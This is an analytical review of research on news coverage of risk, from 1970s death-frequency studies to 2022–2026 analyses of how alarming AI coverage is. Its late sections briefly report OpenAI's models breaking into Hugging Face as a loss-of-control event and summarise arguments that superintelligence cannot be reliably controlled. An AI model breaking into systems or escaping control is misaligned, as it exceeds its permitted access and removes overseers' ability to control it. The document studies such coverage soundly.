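*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) listed 41 causes of death in the United States, from botulism to heart disease, with the yearly death rate for each, and counted the deaths that a local daily newspaper reported over a year. The newspaper never mentioned 19 of the causes, including diabetes and breast cancer, and it reported homicide 9.6 times as often as suicide, although suicide killed more people (quoted in Pachur, 2024, *The perception of dramatic risks*). A companion study by Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic (1979, quoted in *Charting Death*) found about three times as many articles on homicide as on all diseases together. By the 1978 list, disease killed about 92 times as many people as homicide, so homicide got roughly 280 times as many articles per death.

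Recent news coverage is no more proportionate to deaths than earlier coverage was. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares deaths from 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with the number of articles that mentioned those causes in the New York Times, the Washington Post and on the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of these deaths but 7% of the coverage. Terrorism killed 16 people that year, and its share of New York Times coverage was more than 18,000 times its share of deaths. Coverage was very similar across the three outlets, despite their different politics. Calvin Isch, a doctoral candidate, searched 823,406 American news articles from 1999 to 2020, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America’s Leading Causes of Death*. He found one article for every 323 deaths from heart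 disease and 36 articles for every death from terrorism.

These ratios measure how much attention the news gives a hazard, not how alarming the coverage is, and an article that mentions terrorism may be sober about it. It also isn't obvious that coverage should be proportional to deaths. Our World in Data acknowledges that a newspaper that constantly covered heart disease and kidney failure would soon go out of business. A murder also raises questions of guilt and policing that a heart attack doesn't.

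For *Reporting on Risk*, Singer and Endreny (1994) followed 15 American newspapers, magazines and television outlets for four months in 1984, and some of them for four weeks in 1960. They found 3,828 stories about hazards and coded 1,275 of them in detail. The number of stories about a hazard was essentially unrelated to the number of people it killed. Largely the same hazards made news in 1960 and 1984. Editors favoured accidents that killed five or more people at once.

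Freudenburg, Coleman and colleagues (1996) seem to contradict this in *Media Coverage of Hazard Events*. They tested what predicted how much coverage 128 hazard events received. Only objective facts, such as the number of casualties and the extent of the damage, predicted the amount of coverage. An event's emotional charge made no significant difference.

Both results can be true because Freudenburg and colleagues compared individual events, while Singer and Endreny compared whole causes of death. Among events, a plane crash that kills 200 people gets more space in the news than one that kills five. Heart disease kills people one at a time and in private, so it rarely produces an event that could be included in such a comparison.

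### What the stories left out

The most detailed count of missing information comes from New Jersey. In 1985 the editors of the state's 26 daily newspapers submitted 248 articles that they considered their best on environmental risk. A team led by Peter Sandman, a specialist in risk communication, coded each of the 6,486 paragraphs, and Sandman summarised the results in *Explaining Environmental Risk* (1986), a booklet from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Only 32% of the paragraphs dealt with risk. Nearly half of those dealt only with whether a substance was present, for example whether a landfill contained dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Only 17% of all paragraphs dealt with how dangerous the substance was. In most of the risk paragraphs, somebody asserted or denied a danger without documentation. A handful of articles gave the official limit, if there was one.

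The rest of the text covered what had happened, who was to blame and what the clean-up would cost. On the grid for reading warnings, these stories were strong on the trigger and weak on likelihood and evidence. Editors were proudest of these stories, so ordinary coverage was probably thinner. Experts who reviewed them felt that the necessary risk information "was simply not there", according to the 1987 report on the study, quoted in *Risk and the environment reporters* (Sachsman, Simon and Valenti, 2004).

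Singer and Endreny saw the same gap in national news. Reporters described harms, such as deaths and destroyed houses, but seldom gave the probability of harm, although the article gives no percentage. Singer and Endreny don't regard the omission as a mistake, since no rule of journalism requires a report on an industrial accident to include the likelihood of another. Reporters' own accounts are consistent with this finding. When Sachsman and colleagues interviewed 354 environment reporters in four regions of the United States between 2000 and 2003, risk assessment ranked last among nine angles the reporters said they used.

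Health news does somewhat better. *Cancer Risk Communication in Mainstream and Ethnic Newspapers* (Stryker, Fishman and colleagues, 2008) examined cancer coverage from 2003, including 1,431 stories in large American newspapers that discussed the risk of getting the disease. About 42% of these stories gave any number for the risk. Of the stories with numbers, 26.2%, or about one in nine of all 1,431, gave both the absolute risk (a person's chance of getting the disease) and the relative risk (how many times as likely it is in one group as in another). A reader who learns only that something doubles the risk can't tell whether the risk rose from one in ten to two in ten or from one in a million to two in a million.

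News coverage of the 1986 nuclear accident at Chernobyl reported radiation exposure poorly. Friedman (1994), in *The Media, Risk Assessment and Numbers*, cites an earlier study which found that American newspapers and networks seldom gave actual radiation levels. Instead, they described levels as "high", "low", "safe" or "dangerous", and rarely said what a normal background level was.

Reporters seem more willing to explain a cause than to quantify its risk. Many of the cancer stories named a cause, such as smoking or sunlight, and left out only the size of the risk. In *Explanation of Risk and Uncertainty in News Coverage of an Anthrax Attack*, Swain analysed 833 American stories about the 2001 anthrax attacks and found plenty of speculation and outrage, but also explanations of how anthrax spreads. Scientists already understood how those harms come about, so these stories don't show whether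 reporters explain a mechanism as readily when experts dispute it.

### Exaggeration and reassurance

The New Jersey stories leaned towards alarm. Of the paragraphs on how dangerous something was, 58% described it as risky, 18% described it as not risky and 24% took a middle position. But these paragraphs made up only 17% of the text, so about one paragraph in ten overall described something as risky. The lean also doesn't prove exaggeration. As the EPA booklet points out, there would have been no story if nobody had alleged a risk, and some of the landfills presumably were dangerous.

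Singer and Endreny compared each story in their sample that cited a published study with the study itself, and found that two-fifths of these stories contained at least one statement that differed substantially from the original. NBC News, for instance, reported that researchers had studied 133 men who suffered massive heart attacks while exercising, but only nine of them had. That error made exercise look more dangerous, but Singer and Endreny do not report how many of the errors exaggerated a danger and how many understated one.

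Some coverage was calmer than its reputation. A presidential commission expected to find sensationalism when it examined a week of news about the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Of the passages that were clearly alarming or reassuring, 60% were reassuring, or 73% when the commission counted only technical matters. The EPA booklet suggests that reporters in a real emergency may try to prevent panic.

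Freudenburg and colleagues compared full news stories with bare factual summaries of the same events. The full stories were less emotional, even for nuclear and toxic hazards, apparently because reporters let officials put the facts in perspective. The researchers suspect that scientists' belief in media hype is due as much to selective perception as to the reporting. Freudenburg concluded that reporters may be underplaying technological dangers, according to *Media underplay technology hazards*.

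Reassuring risk comparisons can also be poorly founded. In 1991 the New York Times reported that some experts now considered exposure to dioxin no riskier than a week of sunbathing. Friedman recounts that the reporter, Keith Schneider, and his editors devised the comparison from charts of risk factors, and that no scientist had made it. Schneider said, however, that he had checked it with three specialists.

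The 2009 swine flu pandemic came to look like "much ado about nothing" (Klemm, Das and Hartmann, 2016, *Swine flu and hype*), and many people accused the media of creating hysteria. Researchers who analysed Dutch newspapers and television found the coverage intensive and alarming, while those who studied the British press judged it largely measured. The Dutch team also found about the same share of alarming messages among news sources as in the media, which suggests that Dutch reporters were mostly passing on the alarm of the people they quoted. The accusation of hysteria also relies on hindsight, since nobody knew in April 2009 how mild the virus would be.

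### Climate change and the word "alarmist"

The debate over climate change made alarmism a topic in the study of language. In *Warm Words* (2006), written for the British think tank the Institute for Public Policy Research, Gill Ereaut and Nat Segnit sorted British public talk about the climate into "repertoires", or recurrent ways of speaking. In the alarmist repertoire, speakers use an urgent tone and words of doom to present climate change as immense and beyond human control. Ereaut and Segnit's main objection to this style was that it might leave people feeling that nothing they did would help.

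Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues (2013) compared earlier projections with what later happened and argued that climate scientists had tended to underestimate changes such as sea-level rise. They suggested that scientists value restraint and fear a reputation for drama, so they "err on the side of least drama". A few underestimates don't establish a general rule, but if the tendency is real, technical assessments understate the risk, and a news story that is more alarming than the official report may be closer to the truth. As for the amount of coverage, Sandman, who spent years criticising the way reporters handle risk, counted global warming among the issues they undercovered.

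### The social amplification of risk

In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and colleagues proposed the "social amplification of risk" framework to explain why a minor hazard can cause an uproar while a serious one gets little attention. They treat news of a hazard as a signal that passes through a chain of "stations", such as scientists, government agencies, newsrooms, campaign groups and friends. At each station people select part of the signal, interpret it, and pass it on with more or less emphasis. The public then reacts, perhaps by avoiding a product or demanding a law, and these reactions do further damage and become news themselves.

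Friedman's account of Alar, a growth regulator that farmers sprayed on apples, follows this course:

1. In early 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, publicised its own estimate of the cancer risk to children, with help from the actress Meryl Streep.
2. The CBS programme *60 Minutes* called the risk "perilously high" and used twelve figures or words standing in for figures in its first two minutes.
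3. Newspapers took up the story. In 13 major ones, Friedman and colleagues found very few actual risk numbers and even less explanation of why the environmental group and the government disagreed.
4. Schools in ten cities banned apples, and growers estimated that they had lost more than $100 million in sales.

Friedman blames the unexplained numbers for the panic. That is plausible, but it is an inference from the order of events, and frightened parents might have reacted the same way to a well-explained estimate.

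News coverage of a serious hazard can also fade. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, was among New Jersey's greatest environmental risks according to the EPA booklet, and newspapers covered it heavily in 1985. Coverage then declined, as the first discoveries were over and no radon industry existed to fight back and create a conflict to report. Sandman, in Nieman Reports, divides risk into "hazard", the technical danger, and "outrage", whatever makes people angry or afraid. In these terms, natural radon is a serious hazard that provokes little outrage. Singer and Endreny note that people tended to ignore radon from natural rock but organised to demand a clean-up when it came from industrial waste.

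The framework is better at describing such cases afterwards than at predicting them. A report for the British safety regulator, HSE (2001), found it useful for raising research questions but judged that it did not fully explain how the many different media affect their audiences. Pachur's results suggest that one weak point is the link between news coverage and people's beliefs. He compared the 1978 data with later data from Germany and Switzerland and found that the media in all three countries gave too much prominence to dramatic causes of death. However, people's estimates of how often those causes kill were similarly distorted only in the 1978 data. The deaths of people they knew seemed to influence them more than the news did.

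### When there are no deaths to count

Calling news coverage of a hazard "amplified" implies that there is a correct estimate of the risk to compare it with. Such an estimate can be hard to find, even for well-studied hazards. Friedman cites a 1988 government draft that collected official estimates of the dioxin dose at which one extra person in a million would get cancer. The highest estimate was more than 1,600 times the lowest, although the agencies had worked from essentially the same study. A newspaper that accurately reported one agency's view could therefore have looked very alarmist by another's.

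Such comparisons are harder to make for new dangers. Lichtenstein and colleagues included only causes of death with yearly statistics and excluded those whose numbers varied sharply from year to year. Their list included smallpox, which had killed nobody in the United States since 1949. They had to leave it out when they calculated how many times more likely other causes of death were, because that would have meant dividing by zero.

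A death toll at or near zero does not by itself show that a hazard was minor. *It Takes Two to Tango* reports that SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease, and bioterrorism together killed fewer than a dozen people in 2003 and drew over 100,000 reports in the American media. The number of articles per death is a poor measure of whether that coverage was excessive, because SARS might have spread much further, and a warning that helps contain an outbreak also lowers the death toll by which critics later judge it. By contrast, Singer and Endreny found numerous stories about the space shuttle in 1984, none of which mentioned any risk. Anyone judging by the record then would have called a warning alarmist, because no shuttle had been lost in flight until *Challenger* exploded in January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

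Human extinction caused by AI has no death rate to compare with news coverage, so nobody can calculate whether newspapers give it far too much space or far too little. Those who assess the risk have to rely on expert judgement, experiments and reasoning about systems that don't exist yet. Coverage of fraud and accidents involving AI is easier to compare with the risk because people can record these incidents as they happen, though past incidents provide little evidence about much more capable systems.

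Some of the older methods don't depend on a death toll, so they can be used before AI's effects are known. Sandman's team could see that an article omitted the exposure limit without knowing how many people the landfill would harm, and a coder can fill in the grid for a story about AI in the same way. Singer and Endreny's comparison of news stories with the studies they cited would also work unchanged. It would show, for example, that some headlines about Hubinger dropped the word "could".

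## How alarming the news about AI is

Most early research on news about AI found that it was favourable to AI. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 studies and found a strong increase in reporting, along with "largely positive evaluations and economic framing", as Nielsen reports in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Many people who build AI have the opposite impression. Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, quotes the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who called the coverage "sensationalised crap". Other computer scientists complained privately to Nielsen about relentless negativity and "killer robots". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher, writes of an "AI panic" and accuses some journalists of playing up possible human extinction and so drawing attention away from harms that AI is already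 doing.

### Coverage before ChatGPT

The older coverage was favourable partly because the industry prompted so much of it. Nielsen describes a 2018 study of British news, led by J. Scott Brennen, in which nearly 60% of the articles were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A Canadian team found very few critical voices and noted that newspapers mostly covered AI as business news.

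Robots were also less common in AI coverage than the complaints suggest, at least in Germany. *Everything, but hardly any science fiction* (Meinungsmonitor Künstliche Intelligenz, 2022) sorted 4,968 German articles from 2018 to 2021 into 25 topics, under headings such as economy, science and politics. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, by Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, examined 818 images from AI articles that six German print titles published in 2019 and 2022/23, and found that people were the dominant subject.

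*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) is the closest reading of how the American press covered AI just before ChatGPT. Three graduate students coded 208 articles about AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. The Journal was the most positive, with benefits outweighing costs in 58% of its articles, and the Post was the most critical, with 29%.

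The drawbacks the articles mentioned were mostly undramatic. More than half of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, which is nearly the opposite of alarm about AI becoming too powerful. About a quarter raised bias or inequality. Only five of the 208 mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and writers who used it tended to criticise the idea. Vicsek and colleagues describe the tone as cautious because the newspapers stuck to everyday uses and present effects. Nine articles in ten were mainly about the present. Of the five that were mainly about the future, four stressed benefits.

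The tone varied widely by speaker. In the table, "invested" people are those with a stake in the AI product under discussion, including university researchers who built it.

| Whom the article cites | Articles | Mostly costs | Mostly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only invested people | 52 | 21% | 71% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 32% | 46% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 71% | 12% |

Developers probably talk reporters into some of their good coverage, but the subject of a story also determines whom a reporter calls. A reporter covering a product launch phones the company, while one covering a biased algorithm phones its critics. Reporters could also resist developers' influence. Among articles that cited only people with a stake in the product, 38% of those in the New York Times still stressed drawbacks, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal, usually because the journalist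 added a negative opinion.

### How often extinction comes up

ChatGPT appeared five months after that sample ends. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides the largest count of the AI dangers then reported in the news. It covers 42,853 English-language articles that 168 outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked out the articles that described any effect of AI and summarised each negative effect in one sentence. The model then sorted the resulting 47,731 sentences, from 16,312 articles, into categories. An article can count towards several rows of this table.

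| Category | What it includes | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, deception, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, emotional harm, lost creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, hate speech, sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, collapse of civilisation | 7.2% |
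| Environmental | Energy and water use, mining | 1.9% |

The existential share, about 1,180 articles, is a percentage of the articles that reported something bad about AI. Those 1,180 are under 3% of all the AI articles in the sample. The table leaves out six categories that the model sorted poorly. With those included, existential risk ranked ninth of twelve by number of sentences.

The model was fairly good at recognising this category. Two of the researchers had coded 1,060 of the sentences by hand. The model found 95% of the sentences they had coded as existential, and they agreed with 75% of the sentences it labelled that way. If it made errors at the same rate on whole articles, the true share would be closer to 6%. The prompt printed in the paper defines existential threats as inequalities in access to AI, apparently because of a copying error, so the model must have relied on the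 category's name.

As with the counts of terrorism stories, a mention of extinction isn't necessarily alarming, and an article that brings it up to dismiss it may well be counted. The existential row also leaves out some catastrophes. Allaham and colleagues put chatbots' advice on building chemical or biological weapons under content safety, although an engineered pandemic is one of the more detailed scenarios for mass death that people worry about.

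### Differences between countries and between left and right

In the 27-country sample, existential risk came up most in Europe and the Middle East, in 9.0% of the articles that reported negative effects. The share was 6.7% in North America and lowest in Africa. Outlets on the right mentioned it somewhat more than outlets on the left (9.1% against 6.8%). The figure for right-wing outlets in Australia and New Zealand was much higher, at 23.1%, but it is based on very few articles. The percentages given for these outlets would fit a sample of 13 articles, three of which mentioned existential risk.

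*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same team, looked more closely at six countries. It analysed 12,385 articles that reported negative effects of AI, using the seven risk categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles, compared with 28.9% of the Indian and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Misuse by malicious people, including through disinformation and cyberattacks, led in Australia (38.6%) and Britain (38.0%) and was lowest in the United States (31.1%). These results don't independently confirm the 27-country study, because the team used the same news database, period and model for both.

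Left- and right-leaning outlets in the United States often covered the same risk with different examples. Outlets on the right devoted 43.1% of their articles on AI's negative effects to malicious use, more than any other group. Their examples included officials who would "make AI woke" and systems that favour left-wing newspapers. Outlets on the left devoted 36.2% to malicious use and wrote about AI spreading far-right conspiracy theories. The gap was wider for discrimination, at 36.1% on the right and 24.9% on the left. Right-leaning outlets reported on chatbots skewed against conservatives, while left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour.

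The repository's category for AI safety, failures and limitations includes human extinction. Allaham and colleagues found that, within this category, left-wing outlets reported weaknesses such as guardrails that users could easily break, while right-wing outlets wrote of "some sort of existential catastrophe" and loss of control over civilisation. The researchers chose these examples and don't report how many articles used such language. About 20% of the American articles fell into the category, but that figure covers both weak guardrails and extinction, so it doesn't measure how common apocalyptic coverage was.

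### The morals of 12,924 articles

A newspaper that publishes many cautionary stories about AI may be especially worried about AI, or it may be gloomy about most things. To tell the two apart, Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared articles about AI with other articles from the same 12 outlets. Four of the outlets were North American (the three dailies that Vicsek and colleagues studied, plus Canada's Globe and Mail), and the others came from China, India and the Middle East. The work went in four steps:

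1. A search for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" between January 2022 and 9 September 2024 returned 48,201 articles.
2. GPT-4o named the three central topics of each article. The researchers kept the 8,924 articles in which AI was one of them.
3. From the rejected articles they drew 1,000 at random for each region, which gave 4,000 for comparison and 12,924 in all.
4. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash stated the moral of each story in one sentence and reduced that sentence to between one and three keywords. Separately, they labelled the sentiment negative, neutral or positive.

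A report on a faulty hiring tool might yield the moral "Companies should test their systems before relying on them", and then the keywords "responsibility" and "caution". The researchers randomly assigned each article one of eight versions of the request to even out the effect of wording. Human annotators checked 100 articles and rated 96% of GPT-4o's keywords and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant. But the two models' rankings of the most common keywords overlapped only modestly, so another reader might not have picked the same keywords, even if they were relevant.

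North American stories about AI leaned towards "skepticism", "risk", "exploitation", "greed" and "bias", and away from "progress" and "cooperation". Greed and exploitation are failings of people and companies, which suggests that many of these stories were more about who controls AI than about AI turning against its makers.

After allowing for the model and the wording of the prompt, Piper and Pearman estimated that 33.1% of North American AI articles were negative, against 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions. But 40.8% of the North American comparison articles were negative, so these four newspapers' articles about AI were negative less often than their other articles. The AI articles were more often neutral, and the ratio of positive to negative articles was about the same in both groups, so the lower share of negative articles doesn't mean the newspapers were more favorable to AI.

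This counts against the view that the North American press has singled AI out, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, all 4,000 comparison articles matched the search for AI, some because they mentioned it in passing and others by accident (a story about Air India, for example), so they aren't a cross-section of the news. Second, the only sentiment question printed in the paper is about how the story portrays *AI*, which makes little sense for an article about an airline. If the models had applied that question literally, they would presumably have labeled most of these articles neutral. They labeled two in five of the North American ones negative, so they were probably rating the story as a whole.

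Piper and Pearman then tested whether negative sentiment accounts for the caution. They counted a moral as cautionary if its keywords included any of 13 words, such as "risk", "safety", "ethics" or "trust". Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American AI articles than in those from other regions. Among articles with the same sentiment label, the gap was 5.0 points, so about two-thirds of the difference in caution is associated with a difference in sentiment. The remaining gap stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when the researchers left out each newspaper in turn, so no single newspaper produced it.

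The adjustment is weaker evidence than the comparison with other news. A story about a chatbot that gave a teenager dangerous advice would get both a negative label and a moral about responsibility because of that advice. So comparing only articles with the same label would shrink the gap even if North American newspapers worried only about AI. The researchers say their analysis doesn't establish causation. The other regions aren't a neutral standard either. For example, China Daily is a state newspaper, and the Chinese government promotes AI.

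None of this measures alarm directly. "Trust" and "transparency" are on the list of cautionary words, so an article urging a hospital to be open about its software counts as cautionary, as would a warning of extinction whose moral was "safety". Negativity also varied by industry. In North America, stories involving politics were the most negative, while those on healthcare, computer chips, retail and finance were generally more positive.

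### Coverage in 2026

The academic counts of news stories about AI's dangers and ethics all end in autumn 2024, long before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face or Coxon resigned from Anthropic. One commercial count, by the media-measurement company CARMA, runs to September 2026. *AI Reputation in Media* (Doglu, 2026), a trade article for public relations staff, summarises CARMA's report, which covers 3,481 articles published from July to September by 500 leading outlets in 44 markets. Articles that framed AI as a risk or harm made up 41% of the total, up from 28% in 2025. In September, fear and concern accounted for 38% of what CARMA calls "emotional signals" and excitement for 32%, the first time fear had been ahead.

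Coverage has clearly become more worried, but the headline figure makes the turn against AI look larger than it is. The other 59% of articles still framed AI as an opportunity. Positive coverage fell from 47% in the first half of the year to 32%, while balanced coverage rose from 12% to 32%. The remainder, presumably negative and neutral articles, shrank from 41% to 36%. Articles that discuss both benefits and dangers seem to have replaced most of the lost positive coverage.

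Doglu attributes much of the change to the Hugging Face break-in, which turned loss of control from a hypothetical risk into a reported event. If that's right, some of the new fear is a response to evidence. Outsiders can't easily check how CARMA identifies an emotional signal, because it restricts access to its report. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for October or November.

### Whether the coverage is a panic

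"Panic" is the wrong word for written English-language news about AI up to late 2024. Extinction was a minor theme, positive coverage was common, and the North American press was at least as gloomy about other subjects. Samuel's team set out to document fear and found it in only about one headline in nine. But the people who complain of a panic are reacting to real stories, and there are several ways both sides can be right.

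Allaham and colleagues found existential risk in roughly 1,180 articles. That was a small share of the total but more than one article a day over 34 months, even though the team could retrieve the text of only about a quarter of the articles it had identified. The number of AI articles in the three American dailies surged in 2023, so even a constant share of frightening stories would have meant many more of them. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of articles with wording of danger also grew, from 37.7% to 44.8%, after ChatGPT's release.

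Content analysis also gives every article the same weight, regardless of how many people read it. A report on hospital scheduling software counts as much as a front-page warning of extinction. But a few stories as widely seen as Coxon's first post can shape what people remember of a year's coverage. Attention also comes in bursts. Vicsek and colleagues discuss "media storms", in which one topic takes up a substantial part of the news for a time. An average over 34 months would smooth out a storm that lasted two weeks.

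The samples miss some of the places where alarm is most likely to appear. Allaham's team could read only articles outside paywalls, and Piper and Pearman's North American articles all came from four established newspapers. None of these researchers counted television discussions, podcasts or social media posts. Someone who hears about AI mostly from those sources could have a very different impression of "the media" that accurately reflects what they hear.

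Some of the complaints probably come from selective memory, as Freudenburg's team suspected of scientists who objected to news about nuclear and toxic hazards. An engineer may remember a picture of the Terminator and forget twenty product announcements. Nielsen instead criticizes reporters for too often taking claims about what AI can do, or might soon do, at face value. This could explain why some critics find the press too enthusiastic about AI and others find it too alarmist. A reporter who repeats a company's promise to cure diseases without checking it may also repeat a prediction of extinction without checking it.

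Weiss-Blatt complains that extinction stories push present harms out of the news. The 27-country count doesn't support her for most of those harms. Societal risks appeared in seven times as many articles as existential ones, and legal and rights-related risks in more than four times as many. The exception is the environment, where her list of neglected problems includes AI's use of energy and water. Existential risk appeared in nearly four times as many articles as environmental risk. It is harder to establish whether extinction stories displaced environmental ones, since editors might have overlooked data centres' water use anyway.

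## Where the causal steps go missing, and whether it matters

Counting how often the news mentions extinction or fraud doesn't show whether anyone explained how either would happen. A few researchers have measured explanation more directly and found many causal steps missing, though speakers with more time left out fewer than news stories do. People disagree about whether a warning needs these steps at all.

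### Threats that nobody describes

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, by Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund, compares AI coverage in the six months before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The dataset contains the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI in 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India.

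Software labelled these sentences with semantic frames. A semantic frame is a type of situation with a set of roles, as a sale has a buyer, a seller and goods. One of the team's examples is "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" The word "warning" evokes the frame Warning, in which "artists" is the Speaker and "against using AI-generated images" is the Topic. The sentence doesn't describe the harm the artists expect.

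The table shows how often six danger-related frames occurred per 10,000 frames of all kinds, calculated from the team's counts.

| Frame | Before ChatGPT | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 7.6 | 22.8 | Tripled |
| Risky situation (something is dangerous) | 23.7 | 44.3 | Up 87% |
| Being at risk (a named person or thing is in danger) | 22.5 | 31.1 | Up 39% |
| Killing | 9.2 | 11.6 | Not significant |
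| Catastrophe | 13.3 | 11.9 | Not significant |
| Causing harm | 2.7 | 2.1 | Not significant |

Language about warning and risk became much more common, but language about killing, catastrophe and harm did not clearly increase. Part of the reason may be that reporters quoted more people, but the frame for statements of any kind rose by only 38%, far too little to account for a tripling of warnings.

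A danger frame doesn't show whether a threat is specific, so two coders read 400 sentences containing one, 200 from each period. One coder found a broad or unspecified threat from AI in 13% of the earlier sentences and 28% of the later ones, and the other found 16% and 30.5%. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but with samples of this size, it could be from about 6 to 23 percentage points.

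The same coding gives little support for the idea that warnings about AI became vaguer. Readers saw more unspecified threats mainly because they saw more threats overall. Sentences that presented AI as a source of danger also became about twice as common, rising from 35% to 64% for one coder and from 31% to 67.5% for the other. If the unspecified threats all belong to this group, as the team's description suggests, their share of it rose from 37% to 44% by one coder's labels and fell from 52% to 45% by the other's. Specific dangers grew too, especially fraud and abuse, and reports appeared of chatbots harming users' mental health.

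The figures also describe sentences, not articles. A reporter might write "Experts warn of the dangers of AI", then "It could help criminals write convincing emails". The second sentence doesn't mention AI by name, so it would not be in the sample, and the first would count as an unspecified threat. The share of articles that never explain the danger is therefore probably lower than 28%. The data end on 31 May 2023, one day after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement about extinction, so they miss nearly all the coverage of it.

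### Errors without a cause

In *AI as We Describe It*, Jiawei Zhou, Lei Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 21,773 items about using language models in health, published between December 2022 and December 2024. They looked for one causal step, how a language model produces its answers. A model builds an answer by repeatedly choosing a probable next piece of text, and it doesn't look anything up unless it has a search tool. It can therefore give an invented drug dose as fluently as a correct one.

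Fewer than 3% of the news articles and research press releases explained any of this. The share was 1.1% on Reddit and 0.2% on TikTok, but 31.0% on YouTube. A small OpenAI model did the coding. In a check against human labels, it missed some explanations but rarely marked one that wasn't there, so the true shares are probably somewhat higher.

Yet 78.9% of the news articles mentioned risks to the quality of information, such as made-up or biased answers. Most of them, then, described the fault without explaining its cause. Zhou and colleagues doubt that the usual term for made-up answers, "hallucination", helps much, because it doesn't explain why the errors occur.

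This does not measure missing causal accounts in general. A reporter can explain how a chatbot's bad advice led a patient to take the wrong dose without mentioning probability, and for most patients that explanation is the more useful part of the story. The coverage also wasn't alarming, since its tone was neutral in the news, positive on average everywhere else, and more positive over the two years. Writers also leave out how the technology works when they praise it.

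### What guests leave out of a three-hour interview

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied a much longer format, the Lex Fridman Podcast, where guests typically talk for two to three hours and the host presses them for their reasons. The researchers used language models to reconstruct the arguments behind 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, from episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. They divided the premises into facts, forecasts, definitions, value judgements and causal claims, which have the form "X leads to Y". The models also supplied implicit premises, which an argument needs but the speaker never states.

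Roman Yampolskiy, for example, concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. He compared such a guarantee to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. The models added the unstated premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. Most listeners would fill that in without noticing, so leaving it out does little harm.

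Speakers stated 95.1% of their forecasts and 90.9% of their facts, but they left implicit 32.3% of their causal premises, the claims about what would bring about the outcomes they forecast.

Leaving out the causal steps matters because the two sides disagree most about causes. On existential risk, causal claims made up 28.6% of the premises but 40.1% of the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences. Factual claims made up 38.6% of the premises but only 19.0% of the root disagreements. Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. A listener who doesn't hear the causal premises can't tell what such speakers disagree about.

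Pessimists on this podcast gave slightly more premises for their conclusions, an average of 5.85, compared with 5.47 for optimistic conclusions and 5.33 for neutral ones. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue their case at greater length. The gap between pessimistic and optimistic conclusions is less than half a premise, and the count includes facts and value judgements, so it doesn't prove that pessimists explain causes more fully. A longer argument is also not necessarily stronger, since any premise it depends on could be wrong. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people who fear AI give no reasons for their fear.

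The study probably makes the explanations look more complete than they were. A causal premise "may or may not describe the mechanism" under its rules, so "misaligned superintelligence leads to extinction" would count as an explicit causal premise even though it omits the steps a sceptic would ask about. But the models worked from summaries of the interviews, so a step that a guest stated could have been left out of the summary and then reconstructed as an implicit premise. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 reconstructed arguments without reservation, but they also checked them against summaries, not recordings.

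### How much the format explains

The health study allows a rough test of whether short formats squeeze out explanations, because it reports the length of the items. Suppose that an explanation of how language models work is equally likely to turn up in any stretch of text. The median YouTube transcript has 3,228 words, and 31% of the transcripts contain an explanation. An item of L words should then contain one with probability

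1 − (1 − 0.31)^(L / 3228)

| Channel | Median words | Expected from length alone | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 3,228 | 31% (by definition) | 31.0% |
| News | 898 | 10% | Under 3% |
| Research press releases | 742 | 8% | Under 3% |
| Reddit | 297 | 3% | 1.1% |
| TikTok | 228 | 3% | 0.2% |

Length alone would account for most of the gap between YouTube and the news, although every shorter format also fell well below its expected figure. The calculation is crude because it treats each item as having the median length for its channel, but it suggests that purpose matters as well as length. Zhou and colleagues attribute YouTube's figure to its many long lectures and tutorials, which are meant to explain things.

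The same person's view can also appear with or without the reasons for it. Axios printed Yampolskiy's p(doom) of 99.99% alongside other people's estimates. On the podcast, just his argument about control had eight premises. Anyone who judged him by the number would think he had explained nothing, but the reporters had no use for his explanation in a list of numbers.

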